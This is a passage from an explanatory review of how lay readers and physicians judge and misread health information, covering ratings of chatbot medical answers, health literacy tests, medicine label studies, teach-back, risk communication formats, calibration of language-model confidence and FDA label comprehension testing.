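Lay people and physicians can also value different things in an AI answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, five physicians and ten lay participants rated three models' answers to 30 questions posted on a medical forum. Each rater saw all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

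| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay raters: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay raters: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay raters: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

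The paper concludes that physicians distinguished between the models while lay raters found them comparably good. This fits the lay raters' trust ratings, which differed by only 0.15 points between the best and worst model. But their ratings for actionability, meaning whether an answer gave clear steps to take, differed by 0.71 points. That was a larger difference than in the physicians' accuracy ratings, and the models came in the same order on both measures. The order was reversed for ease of understanding, where the model that physicians thought most accurate came last.

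One plausible reason is that a more complete answer takes more effort to read. Among ChatGPT's 30 answers, those that physicians rated more complete tended to get lower lay ratings for ease of understanding (a correlation of −0.38). But this was one of 45 correlations the researchers calculated between lay and physician ratings, and about two would pass the usual significance test by chance alone. Eight did, so there is probably some real pattern, but any single correlation is weak evidence.

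Each lay average is based on 300 ratings, all from the same ten people. Their average age was about 25, and most had a degree or were studying for one. A group this small can show that lay people and physicians sometimes rank the same answers differently, but not how often this happens among patients in general, or how large the difference would be among older people or those with less education. Ratings also can't show whether the lay raters understood the answers correctly.

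Physicians and patients may also disagree because they compare AI with different alternatives. In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people with type 2 diabetes in northern China and collected 784 questions these patients recalled asking AI tools. Seven physicians then scored four models' answers to 66 of these questions and explained their concerns in interviews.

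The patients gave AI an average of 9.05 out of 10 for convenience and 8.19 for accessibility. The physicians worried about missing warnings. One physician recalled an answer about metformin, a common diabetes drug, that understated the need to stop taking it before a scan with contrast dye. Chen and colleagues conclude that patients judged AI against having no information, while physicians judged it against what would be clinically adequate. Both judgements could be reasonable. A patient who can't get an appointment may well be better off with an incomplete answer than with none, unless the answer leaves out a warning that applies to them.

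Patients and physicians did agree on some weaknesses. Patients gave AI only 5.10 for psychological support and 5.62 for personalisation, and physicians also criticised its formulaic reassurance and generic advice. This is some evidence that clinicians can recognise what patients find lacking. But the patients rated their general experience of AI, not the answers the physicians scored, so some of the apparent disagreement could come from differences between the answers.

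The physicians' rubric also shows how much expert reviewers can assume about the reader. It allotted 20 of its 120 points to clarity, including accessible, non-technical language, and ChatGPT averaged 17.90 of those 20. All seven physicians had a doctorate. Of the 21 patients whose questions they used, five had no formal education and two had finished only primary school, and nobody asked these patients what they thought the answers meant.

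## How readers with limited health literacy misread correct instructions

Several of the studies described so far tested unusually well-educated lay readers. Studies of medicine labels, which have included many more people who read poorly, show that a short, correct instruction with no jargon can still mislead a large share of its readers.

### What health literacy tests measure

*Low health literacy predicts decline in physical function among older adults* describes three commonly used tests of health literacy, each of which asks people to do something different. In one, the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM), a person reads 66 health-related words aloud and gets a point for each one they pronounce correctly. A score of 44 or below counts as low. REALM scores correlate with reading level, but the test doesn't check whether people know what the words mean. A patient could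 pronounce "negative" correctly and still think that negative margins mean there was never any cancer.

The Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults (TOFHLA) is closer to ordinary reading. Its 50 reading items are blanks in passages where every fifth to seventh word is missing, and the person picks the best word for each blank from four options. An invented example is "Do not ___ anything for six hours before the test", where the right choice is "eat". Another 17 items test numeracy with materials such as a prescription label or an appointment slip.

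In the Newest Vital Sign test, an interviewer asks six questions about a nutrition label, which *A critical review of population health literacy assessment* identifies as the label for an ice cream. Such a question might require multiplying the calories per serving by the number of servings to find the calories in the whole tub. A score of 0 or 1 means limited literacy is likely, and a score of 4 or more counts as adequate literacy.

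Someone who reads fluently but struggles with arithmetic could do well on REALM and badly on the Newest Vital Sign, so "low health literacy" may describe somewhat different people depending on which test a study uses.

### How many adults have limited health literacy

The US government measured health literacy nationally in 2003, using tasks based on real health materials. *The Health Literacy of America's Adults* (Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2006) reports the results for more than 19,000 people aged 16 and over. In one task, people read a one-page article about high blood pressure and explained why it is hard to know whether you have it. Answers such as "Symptoms are not usually present" counted as correct, and 74% of adults gave a correct answer.

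| Level | Share of adults | Correct on the blood pressure task | Another task at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below Basic | 14% | 10% | Find what a patient may drink before a medical test |
| Basic | 22% | 71% | Give two reasons to test a person who has no symptoms |
| Intermediate | 53% | 94% | Use a label to work out when to take a medicine, given mealtimes |
| Proficient | 12% | 100% | Calculate a year's insurance costs from a table |

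Correct answers rise steeply with people's scores partly because this task was one of the 28 used to calculate those scores. The medicine task may be more informative. Kutner and colleagues placed it at 253 on the scale, the score at which a person had a 67% chance of getting it right. The average adult scored 245, and so had a slightly lower chance of working out when to take the medicine.

Only 3% of adults with a bachelor's degree were at the lowest level of health literacy, compared with 49% of those who had not finished high school. A panel of graduates would therefore include almost nobody from the group most likely to misread an answer. The assessment may also understate how difficult some AI answers are, because none of its tasks required specialised health vocabulary such as "resection margins".

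This series has no later figures, but a survey of general skills gives some indication of health literacy today. According to the National Center for Education Statistics' *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024), 28% of working-age US adults scored at Level 1 or below in literacy in 2023, up from 19% in 2017. In numeracy the share rose from 29% to 34%. These levels aren't equivalent to the ones in the table, and the survey leaves out most retired people, who had the lowest health literacy scores in 2003.

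### Reading a label, understanding it and applying it

Terry Davis, a researcher at Louisiana State University, led a study that tested how well patients could use the instructions on medicine bottles. It appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2006. Davis and colleagues recruited 395 English-speaking adults from the waiting rooms of three clinics that mostly served people on low incomes. Lin (2007), in *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions*, and Patient Care's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients* describe the procedure:

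1. An interviewer showed each patient five labelled bottles and asked, "How would you take this medicine?"
2. Three physicians, who knew nothing about the patient, marked each reply. To be correct, it had to give the right dose, timing and duration.
3. A second panel of five people settled the 147 replies on which the physicians disagreed.
4. Patients who had correctly stated the instruction for guaifenesin, a cough medicine, counted out a day's supply using sweets as tablets.
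5. The interview ended with a literacy test, REALM.

The raters marked 374 of the 1,975 replies (19%) wrong. About half of the errors concerned the dose, and over a quarter concerned how often to take it. Patients admitted they couldn't read in only 3.2% of the wrong replies, and failed to find the instruction in another 5.8%. So most of the errors came from people who had apparently found and read the right words. For example, MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading* reports that patients commonly thought they should give a child a tablespoon of the antibiotic amoxicillin instead of a teaspoon, which would triple the correct dose.

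Some of the errors may have been omissions. Patient Care names the amoxicillin label as the hardest, while MDedge names the label for trimethoprim, another antibiotic. Both labels included an instruction to take the medicine for seven days, and a patient who understood this but forgot to mention it would still have been marked wrong.

The next table combines results from MDedge and California Healthline's *Patient Safety*.

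| Literacy on REALM | Share of patients | Misunderstood at least one of five labels | Counted the right number of guaifenesin tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 52% | 37.7% | 80% |
| Marginal | 29% | 51% | 63% |
| Low | 19% | 63% | 35% |

The guaifenesin label read "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", or four tablets a day. Of the 75 people in the low-literacy group, 53 (70.7%) stated this instruction correctly but only 26 (34.7%) counted out the right number of tablets, so at least 27 people stated the instruction correctly and then got the number wrong. Michael Wolf, one of the researchers, told Patient Care that the most common mistake was to take two tablets a day. He blamed the awkward wording more than the arithmetic, although the study could not separate their effects.

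The task shows why reading, understanding and applying an instruction need separate tests. Pronouncing the words on the label shows only that a patient can read them. Patients who state the instruction correctly may understand it, or they may just be repeating the label. To count out the tablets, they have to turn the two numbers into a plan for the day. If the interview had stopped at the spoken reply, the failure rate in the low-literacy group would have been 29% instead of 65%.

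Tests of AI answers involve the same choice. Suppose a chatbot gives the guaifenesin instruction word for word. The instruction is accurate, brief and free of jargon, so experts scoring it with a rubric would probably give it full marks for correctness and clarity. If a comprehension test asked how many tablets to take and how often, readers might also pass by copying the instruction. Asking how many tablets they will have taken by bedtime would be much more likely to reveal a misunderstanding.

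The result would also depend on who took the test. About two thirds of all patients counted correctly, but if Davis and colleagues had recruited only people with adequate literacy, the figure would have been 80% and the label would have looked considerably safer. Regulated tests of drug labels address this by setting quotas for readers with limited literacy. Even among patients with adequate literacy, more than a third misunderstood at least one of the five labels.

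The study measured what people said and counted in a clinic, using medicines that no one had prescribed for them. AHRQ PSNet's *Literacy and misunderstanding prescription drug labels* (2011) notes that the study didn't directly evaluate whether misunderstanding led to medication errors. Dean Schillinger, a physician who wrote an editorial on the study, pointed to some evidence that it can. In other research, patients who misunderstood the label on their own warfarin, a blood thinner, were more likely to have unsafe results from the treatment.

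### Labels that give times of day

The American College of Physicians Foundation's *Improving Prescription Drug Container Labeling in the United States* (2007) describes health literacy as depending on both a person's abilities and the demands the health system makes on them. If a label's wording is part of the problem, clearer wording should help because it lowers those demands without requiring patients to become better readers.

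Wolf and others developed a standard format that divides the day into morning, noon, evening and bedtime. AHRQ's *Explicit and Standardized Prescription Medicine Instructions* says the format was meant to replace vague instructions and ones that leave patients to work out when to take a medicine. The guaifenesin label would become "Take 2 tablets in the morning and 2 tablets in the evening". In several trials with made-up prescriptions, people who saw labels like this were better at showing how much to take and when, and those with low literacy benefited most.

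Wolf, Davis and colleagues then tested the format on people's own medicines in *A Patient-Centered Prescription Drug Label to Promote Appropriate Medication Use and Adherence*. Between 2009 and 2012 they enrolled 845 patients with diabetes or high blood pressure at eight health centres in Virginia, and randomly assigned them to new or standard labels. The researchers counted a patient as knowing the regimen if, for every medicine, the patient could give the number of pills per dose, the hour of each dose and the daily total. They measured adherence (whether patients took the medicines as prescribed) by asking patients and counting their remaining pills.

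| | New label | Standard label |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the regimen at the start | 76.9% | 70.1% |
| Knew the regimen at 3 months | 82.6% | 79.0% |
| Knew the regimen at 9 months | 85.9% | 77.4% |
| Adherent at 9 months, by their own report | 85.8% | 79.3% |
| Adherent at 9 months, by pill count | 33.8% | 28.0% |

Every difference favours the new label, but only the difference in knowledge at nine months was statistically significant. By then the researchers had lost 59% of the English speakers and 35% of the Spanish speakers, which makes even that result less reliable. The new label also had larger type, more white space and a picture of the dose, so the trial can't show how much the wording contributed.

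Among patients with limited literacy, the odds of adherence by pill count were about five times higher with the new label. This result matters most for readers at risk, but it is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 22.37, so the true effect could be slight or very large. The researchers also examined several other subgroups. A smaller trial did not support this finding. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* summarises this 2018 pilot with 76 hospital patients, in which explicit times gave those with limited health literacy no additional benefit.

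The last two rows of the table may matter more for judging AI answers than the difference between the labels. At nine months most patients knew how to take their medicines and reported taking them, but only about three in ten were adherent by pill count. Wolf and colleagues point out that a label can't remove barriers such as cost and side effects. Better comprehension may therefore prevent fewer unsafe acts than a comprehension test suggests, and asking people what they did may not reveal the shortfall.

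Even a simple change of wording can be hard to introduce. In *Efficiency, Efficacy, and Power in the Implementation of a Medication Adherence Aid*, Cherian, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) interviewed pharmacists in a public health system that had tried to adopt the new format with limited success. The researchers found that inadequate technology, pressure to work quickly and professional hierarchies hindered its adoption.

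### Teach-back

A patient can still misread a clearer label without anyone noticing. In teach-back, a health worker tests one patient's comprehension by explaining something and asking the patient to restate it in their own words. The health worker then corrects any mistakes and checks again until the patient gets it right.

In *Teach-back*, Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020) reviewed 20 studies and judged the method effective in 19. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests. They rated only four studies as high quality and seven as weak, and the outcomes ranged from inhaler technique to scores on a happiness questionnaire. Nine studies involved more than one teaching session, so where the comparison group got less teaching, the extra time and attention could explain some of the benefit.

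One of the better studies randomly assigned 408 emergency patients with low health literacy to ordinary discharge instructions, with or without teach-back. The teach-back group understood more about their medicines, self-care and follow-up, but was no more satisfied. A satisfaction survey alone would not have shown the improvement.

The benefit of teach-back may not last. A study of 171 people with diabetes compared education alone with education plus teach-back, which comes closer to isolating the method's effect. The teach-back group remembered more immediately afterwards, but not two weeks later. This was one of the studies the reviewers rated weak, and others found improvements after a month or more.

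Evidence on health outcomes is harder to interpret. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* describes a heart failure programme in which 30-day readmissions fell from 27.0% to 10.2%. But the programme included other changes to care besides teach-back, and most such evidence comes from observational studies and quality improvement projects. In a more direct study of teach-back, patients who answered correctly in hospital were not significantly less likely to be readmitted.

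Clinicians may also use teach-back far less than they think. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports that a group of trainee doctors believed they used it 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After training, actual use rose to 53%.

A developer could build teach-back into a chatbot, which would at least use it consistently. But health workers or researchers did the checking in the studies that Talevski and colleagues reviewed, so those studies provide no direct evidence that a chatbot could do it well. Two problems seem likely. If the chatbot accepted "two tablets twice a day" as a correct restatement, it would miss people who say this but then count out two tablets for the day instead of four. And if its original answer was wrong, it might "correct" a patient who had sensibly doubted it.

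### Whether low literacy causes poor health

People with low health literacy tend to be in worse health, but it is unclear how much of this results from misunderstanding health information. Kutner and colleagues found that average literacy scores rose with each step up in self-reported health. They also found lower scores among older people, people in poverty and people with less schooling, all of whom might have worse health for other reasons. They warn against drawing causal conclusions from these results.

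Illness might also lower people's health literacy scores. Studies that follow people over time can partly address this. One such study of older adults found that low health literacy predicted a later decline in physical function, which makes it less likely that the decline caused the low scores. But the early stages of a cognitive illness could lower someone's score first and damage their physical health later.

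According to MDedge's *Low Literacy Limits Label Comprehension*, Schillinger similarly objected that the label study by Davis and colleagues had not accounted for patients' cognitive function or eyesight, either of which could explain why they misunderstood labels. Schillinger added that the omission did not weaken the finding that many patients can't understand or follow the instructions.

The trials of labels and teach-back changed how people received information but not their literacy, so they don't establish how literacy itself affects health. To measure that, researchers would have to improve the reading skills of a randomly chosen group and then follow everyone's health, probably for years.

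People with low health literacy scores belong in a test of an AI answer, whatever the cause. If they misread the answer more often, leaving them out will make it look safer than it is. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Larger type might be enough for a patient with poor eyesight, while a patient with memory problems may need a shorter answer or a relative's help. Simpler vocabulary might do little for either of them.

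## How lay readers misread risk figures, probability words and confident wording

The guaifenesin label required readers to combine two small whole numbers. An AI answer about a test result or a side effect may require them to combine percentages, or to guess what a percentage refers to or how often something "rare" happens. University students and doctors often misinterpret such figures and words too. This is a problem for expert review, because a physician who shares a misreading is unlikely to write a criterion against it.

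### What a positive test result means

Suppose a 40-year-old woman has a positive mammogram at a routine screening and asks a chatbot how worried she should be. The chatbot replies that 1% of women her age who go for screening have breast cancer, 80% of women with the disease test positive, and 9.6% of women without it test positive.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, used this problem to study how people reason about such results. The 80% is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another is true. It is the chance of a positive test given cancer, but the woman wants to know the chance of cancer given a positive test. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

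P(cancer given a positive test) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

Few patients would attempt that calculation. It becomes much easier with natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single group:

- Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer.
- Of those 10 women, 8 test positive.
- Of the other 990 women, about 95 also test positive.

So 103 women test positive and 8 of them have cancer, which is again about 7.8%. The reader needs only one addition and one division, because the counts already reflect how rare the disease is.

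Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student saw every problem in two of four versions, a week apart. Some versions gave three figures, as in the mammogram example. Others gave two that were already partly combined, such as the 103 women who tested positive and the 8 of them who had cancer. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method.

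| Share of correct answers | Three figures | Two figures |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 16% | 28% |
| Natural frequencies | 46% | 50% |

The students' most common mistake was to multiply the share of people with the condition by the share of those people who test positive. For the mammogram this gives 0.8%, about a tenth of the true figure, and a woman who believed it might skip her follow-up appointment. Other students gave the second share, 80%, as the answer. Physicians tended to make a similar mistake in an earlier study by David Eddy, where 95 out of 100 put the woman's chance of cancer between 70% and 80%. Natural frequencies help physicians too. In a later experiment by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), 46% of physicians' answers were correct in this format.

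Even with natural frequencies, about half of the students' answers were wrong. When McDowell and Jacobs pooled the research in 2017, only 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities.

These experiments measured whether people could work out the answer for themselves. A chatbot could do the arithmetic and tell the woman that about 8 in every 103 women with a positive result have cancer. Natural frequencies would then mainly help explain why the figure is so low. A reply with only the three percentages would be accurate, but the reader would still have to work out the chance of cancer from them, which is the hardest step.

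### Relative risk and the 1995 pill warning

In October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills doubled the risk of thrombosis, a blood clot in a vein, compared with older pills. Gigerenzer (2009) reports in *Making sense of health statistics* that about 1 in 7,000 women on the older pills had a thrombosis, compared with about 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. This is a relative increase of 100% and an absolute increase of 1 in 7,000. A woman who heard only that the risk had doubled could not tell whether it was large or tiny.

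The warning was broadly right. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Combined hormonal contraceptives*, about 9 to 12 in every 10,000 women who take the main third-generation pills for a year develop a clot. The figure is 5 to 7 for a common type of older pill and 2 for women who are not pregnant and use no such contraceptive. The difference between the newer and older pills is four or five clots per 10,000 women a year, which is larger than the difference in Gigerenzer's figures but still a small risk.

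The official message also included some context. Four days after the announcement, the Health Secretary, Stephen Dorrell, stressed to the UK Parliament that women should keep taking their pills until they had seen a doctor, and that pregnancy carried about twice the thrombosis risk of the pills in question (Hansard, 1995). He said that almost every affected woman had understood this, citing the calm tone of women who had rung an official helpline, which took 2,832 calls that weekend. But a calm caller may still have misunderstood the warning, and most of the million or so women affected never rang.

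Pregnancies rose after the warning. Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year, at a cost of £4–6 million to the health service. In *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011) compared conceptions before and after October 1995 with the same months a year earlier. They estimate that the warning raised conceptions by about 7%, abortions by about 9% and births by 6–7%. Most of the effect was among women under 25 and those of lower socioeconomic status. They found no similar jump after October 1996 or October 1997, so a seasonal pattern is an unlikely explanation.

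It is less clear that these women became pregnant because they had misread a relative risk. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (Martin, Hilton and Kerry, 1997) examined prescriptions at 100 general practices. Six months after the warning, the share of women with a prescription for any pill had fallen by only 3.5%, and women already on the pill had stopped getting prescriptions at the same rate as the year before. The main change was a switch from third-generation pills, which fell from 53.4% to 18.1% of pill prescriptions, to second-generation pills, which rose from 20.1% to 48.4%.

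A woman who switches pills incorrectly can become pregnant, and Martin and colleagues recommend warning women about this in any future scare. Prescription records would also not show whether a woman stopped taking her pills for a few weeks while she waited for an appointment. Some doctors still had not received the official letter by the end of the day after the announcement, so they may have had little to tell patients who called.

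Gigerenzer argues that reporting the absolute risk would have prevented the panic. That is plausible, but no comparable group of women received the absolute figure instead. The episode is strong evidence that a broadly accurate warning can do harm, and weaker evidence that the relative figure caused that harm.

Doctors can misread relative risks as well. Gigerenzer describes a study of 150 gynaecologists in which a third did not understand what a 25% risk reduction from mammography screening meant. Most of those who got it wrong thought that screening 1,000 women would prevent 250 deaths from breast cancer, when the best estimate was about one.

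True figures other than relative risks can also mislead readers. Suppose two groups of men all die of prostate cancer at 70. Doctors diagnose one group from symptoms at 67, so none of these men survive five years after diagnosis. Screening finds the other group's cancers at 60, so all of these men do. Five-year survival is 0% in the first group and 100% in the second, but the screened men lived no longer. If a chatbot quoted these survival rates to a man deciding whether to be screened, the figures would be correct, but he would very likely conclude that screening saves lives.

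### Percentages with no reference class

A percentage is always a share of something, called its reference class. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist meant that three to five out of every ten patients had such problems, and patients seemed less anxious once he put it that way. He discovered the misunderstanding only because he eventually asked patients what they thought the percentage meant.

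Gigerenzer and colleagues tested a more familiar percentage on 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York. They asked what a forecast of a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant and offered three interpretations:

- It will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow.
- It will rain for 30% of the time tomorrow.
- It will rain in 30% of the region tomorrow.

The researchers counted "days" as the correct interpretation. About two thirds of New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. Europeans mostly preferred "time", and in every European city people picked "days" most often as the least appropriate option. When explaining the forecast in their own words, several people in New York and Berlin said it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

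Across the whole sample, people who had lived with these forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose "days" (a correlation of 0.2). Americans had heard the forecasts since 1965, which might help explain the result for New York, but the Dutch had heard them since 1975 without learning much about what they mean. Misreadings also persist in the United States. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Joslyn reports that many people take a 20% chance of rain to mean rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time.

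Some of the confusion came from the experts. The Dutch weather service's website explained a 10–30% chance as rain "almost nowhere", which encourages the "region" interpretation. Meteorologists don't always agree on a definition either, so some specialists might dispute which answer is correct, even for this simple question.

The misreadings barely affected what people planned to do. The researchers asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 55.9% for people who chose "days", 53.5% for "time" and 50.6% for "region". Most of the Europeans would have failed a comprehension test, although their misunderstanding was close to harmless. The same kind of mistake about Prozac could matter much more, since it might lead a patient to refuse treatment. Anyone who tests AI answers therefore needs to consider what a misreading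 would lead the reader to do.

AI tools can leave out the reference class too. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and Homm, 2026), 15 people tried a display that used a machine learning model to estimate the risk of type 2 diabetes. They could change a sample patient's age, weight and smoking status and see the risk percentage change. Some couldn't tell whether the percentage meant the chance of having diabetes now or of developing it later. One asked whether it covered the next ten years or a lifetime.

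Ngai and colleagues also compared participants' ratings of their own understanding of the display with scores the researchers gave them after interviews. For the main risk display, six of the nine people with complete scores understood more than they had thought. This is the opposite of the overconfidence that worries many researchers, but the evidence is weak because the participants were the researchers' classmates, lab-mates and relatives, most had a background in science or technology, and the self-ratings and researchers' scores may not be on the same scale. The participants' questions about the time period are more useful, because a developer could answer them with a few extra words on the screen.

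### Words for the risk of side effects

Writers can describe risks in words instead of numbers, but readers may attach very different numbers to those words. European guidelines recommended five terms for drug leaflets, from "very common" (more than 10% of patients) to "very rare" (less than 0.01%). *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients* (Knapp, Raynor and Berry, 2004) tested two of these terms on 120 people in Leeds who were taking a statin after heart surgery or a heart attack. Each person read about one side effect, constipation or pancreatitis, with its frequency given as a word or a number, and then estimated how likely it was.

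| Side effect | What patients read | Official range of the word | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | "common" | 1–10% | 34.2% |
| Constipation | 2.5% | | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | "rare" | 0.01–0.1% | 18% |
| Pancreatitis | 0.04% | | 2.1% |

The average estimate for "rare" was at least 180 times the risk the word officially meant. Numbers worked much better, but people who had just read that the risk was 0.04% still gave an average estimate about 50 times higher. A few very high guesses can pull up an average, so the typical patient's estimate may have been closer to the correct figure.

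Studies with larger samples had similar results. *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002) reports four studies with more than 750 people, in which the European terms led to "gross overestimation of risk". In a 2016 online survey of 1,003 adults in England, more than 80% thought that a mild side effect described as "common" affected more than one in ten patients. Their answers were almost the same for "very common", "likely" and "high chance". They seemed to sort all the terms into little more than "likely" and "unlikely". If so, a chatbot can't solve the problem by choosing its probability words more carefully.

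In the Leeds study, patients who read a word rather than a number also viewed the medicine more negatively. A patient who thinks a statin carries an 18% chance of pancreatitis could reasonably decide to stop taking it, and might then have another heart attack. How often this happens is uncertain. *Words or numbers* (2014), a systematic review, found that words affected what people said they would do about taking a drug more than numbers did, but only by about half a point on a six-point scale, a small to moderate effect.

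The direction of the error also depends on the subject. Overestimating a side effect may put people off a useful medicine. But if a chatbot told someone with chest pain that a heart attack was "unlikely", and they sorted probability words into two groups, they might conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

### Formats that help

The best results in this area come from the drug facts box, a simple table developed by Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin of Dartmouth. It shows what happened to people who took a drug beside what happened to people who took a placebo. WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* describes their box for the sleeping pill Lunesta. People with insomnia fell asleep in 30 minutes with the drug and in 45 minutes with a placebo. A reader can see at once that the benefit is 15 minutes.

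They tested the box in two randomised trials published in 2009. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, 231 adults compared two heartburn drugs and 219 compared two cardiovascular drugs. All were aged 35 to 70 and answered by post. Some received advertisements with the usual brief summary, and others received them with a facts box. According to Dartmouth Medicine, 72% of those with the box correctly identified how much one drug, Concor, reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those without it. Without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold. Woloshin told WNYC that 68% of people with the box chose the objectively better drug, compared with about 30% of those with standard information.

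These effects are far larger than most others in research on risk communication, perhaps partly because the usual advertisements gave readers so little information. The trials compared a box full of data with summaries that the Dartmouth team considered short of data, so they can't separate the benefit of the layout from the benefit of having the numbers. An AI answer that already contained the right numbers might gain less from a table. The participants were also making hypothetical choices, with no symptoms, costs or doctor's opinion to consider.

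The table doesn't work for everyone. Dartmouth Medicine also reports an earlier test of a similar table, in which two thirds of people with some college education answered at least four of five questions correctly, compared with half of those whose education ended with high school.

Icon arrays, also called pictographs, show risk as a grid of small figures. A 3% risk might appear as 100 figures with three coloured in, so readers see both the people affected and those unaffected. Ngai and colleagues cite a review which found that people generally understood pictographs and tables better than other formats, though they preferred bar charts. Pictographs may particularly suit older people and those with low numeracy. But the review also found that they can make people overestimate a risk and avoid it too readily, and other studies found that the type of graphic made no difference to how patients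 interpreted a risk. On this evidence, choosing a format by asking readers which they like would tend to favour bar charts over formats they understand better.

### How sure an AI answer sounds

Readers also have to judge how likely an answer is to be right, usually from its wording alone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares readers' judgements with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to the option it picks in a multiple-choice test. In one illustration, the model's confidence is 0.46, but a reader of its explanation puts the chance that it is right at 0.95.

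The experiments measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between readers' confidence in the answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well readers' confidence and the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model's internal probabilities separate them better than readers can, the model's text has failed to convey some useful information.

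The researchers recruited 301 people and used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The questions were hard enough that most participants would have had to rely on the explanation. In the first experiment, people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. In the second, the researchers had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, with three lengths for each level.

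People overestimated the accuracy of the ordinary answers, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which a model was unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and a reader used to a more reliable chatbot would have had no warning of that. But the choice of questions can't explain why longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate.

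The effect of length is a problem for expert rubrics that reward completeness, because answers that cover more criteria are usually longer. If an answer's central claim is wrong, the extra correct material may make readers more willing to believe it.

When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. For example, an answer with low internal confidence might begin by stating that the model was not sure. This improved readers' judgement without any change in the model's knowledge. But the method works only as well as the confidence measure behind it, and a developer without access to the internal probabilities may have to ask the model how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that the confidence of current commercial models exceeds their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard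 tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Wording based on such estimates would therefore mislead readers most on hard questions.

Expressions of doubt are also probability words, with the same weaknesses as "common" and "rare". If a chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is "probably" a strained muscle, he might take this to mean that most people with his symptoms have a strained muscle, that the diagnosis is fairly certain in his case, or simply that the problem isn't his heart. A better answer would tell him separately how often pain like his turns out to be serious and what missing information about him could change the advice.

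## How drug labels and other public documents are tested on readers

Before a medicine can be sold, regulators in the United States and the European Union can require the company to show that ordinary readers understand the label or leaflet, even if an expert has approved the wording. Their guidance covers whom to recruit, how to word the questions and what counts as a pass. Much of it could apply to AI answers.

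### What the FDA asks of a non-prescription drug

People who buy a drug off the shelf may have only the label to go by. US law treats a drug as misbranded if an ordinary person is unlikely to read and understand the required wording, and the regulations extend this to people "of low comprehension". So for some non-prescription drugs, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants consumer studies as well as clinical trials. There are three main steps, though not every drug needs all of them:

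1. In a label comprehension study, people read the label and apply it to imaginary cases.
2. In a self-selection study, they decide whether the drug is suitable for them.
3. In an actual-use study, they take the drug home, and researchers record how they use it.

Under the FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), a company first lists the messages a buyer has to understand, such as the dose, who must not take the drug and when to stop. The messages with the most serious clinical consequences become the primary objectives, and the company sets a target comprehension rate for each before the study starts. The guidance sets no universal pass mark, because the target should depend on how much harm a misunderstanding could do.

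Most of the advice on questions aims to stop readers from getting the right answer without understanding the label. One sample question gives a boy's age and weight and asks how many teaspoons he should have, so the reader has to use the dosing table. Another asks whether it is okay for a pregnant woman to take the drug. A guess would be right half the time, so the interviewer also asks the reader to explain the answer. Readers may look at the label throughout, so that the study doesn't test their memory.

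The FDA also advises against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice option when it is the correct answer. People who don't know the answer may choose it because it sounds responsible. Chatbots' health answers often end with advice to see a doctor, so a reader who understood nothing else could pick that option and appear to have understood the whole answer.

The sample should be drawn from almost everyone who might use the drug, interested in it or not. It should also include people with limited literacy, in proportion to their share of the population and in large enough numbers to analyse separately. Researchers have to identify them with a literacy test, because years of schooling are an unreliable measure of literacy.

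### Whether readers can apply a label to themselves

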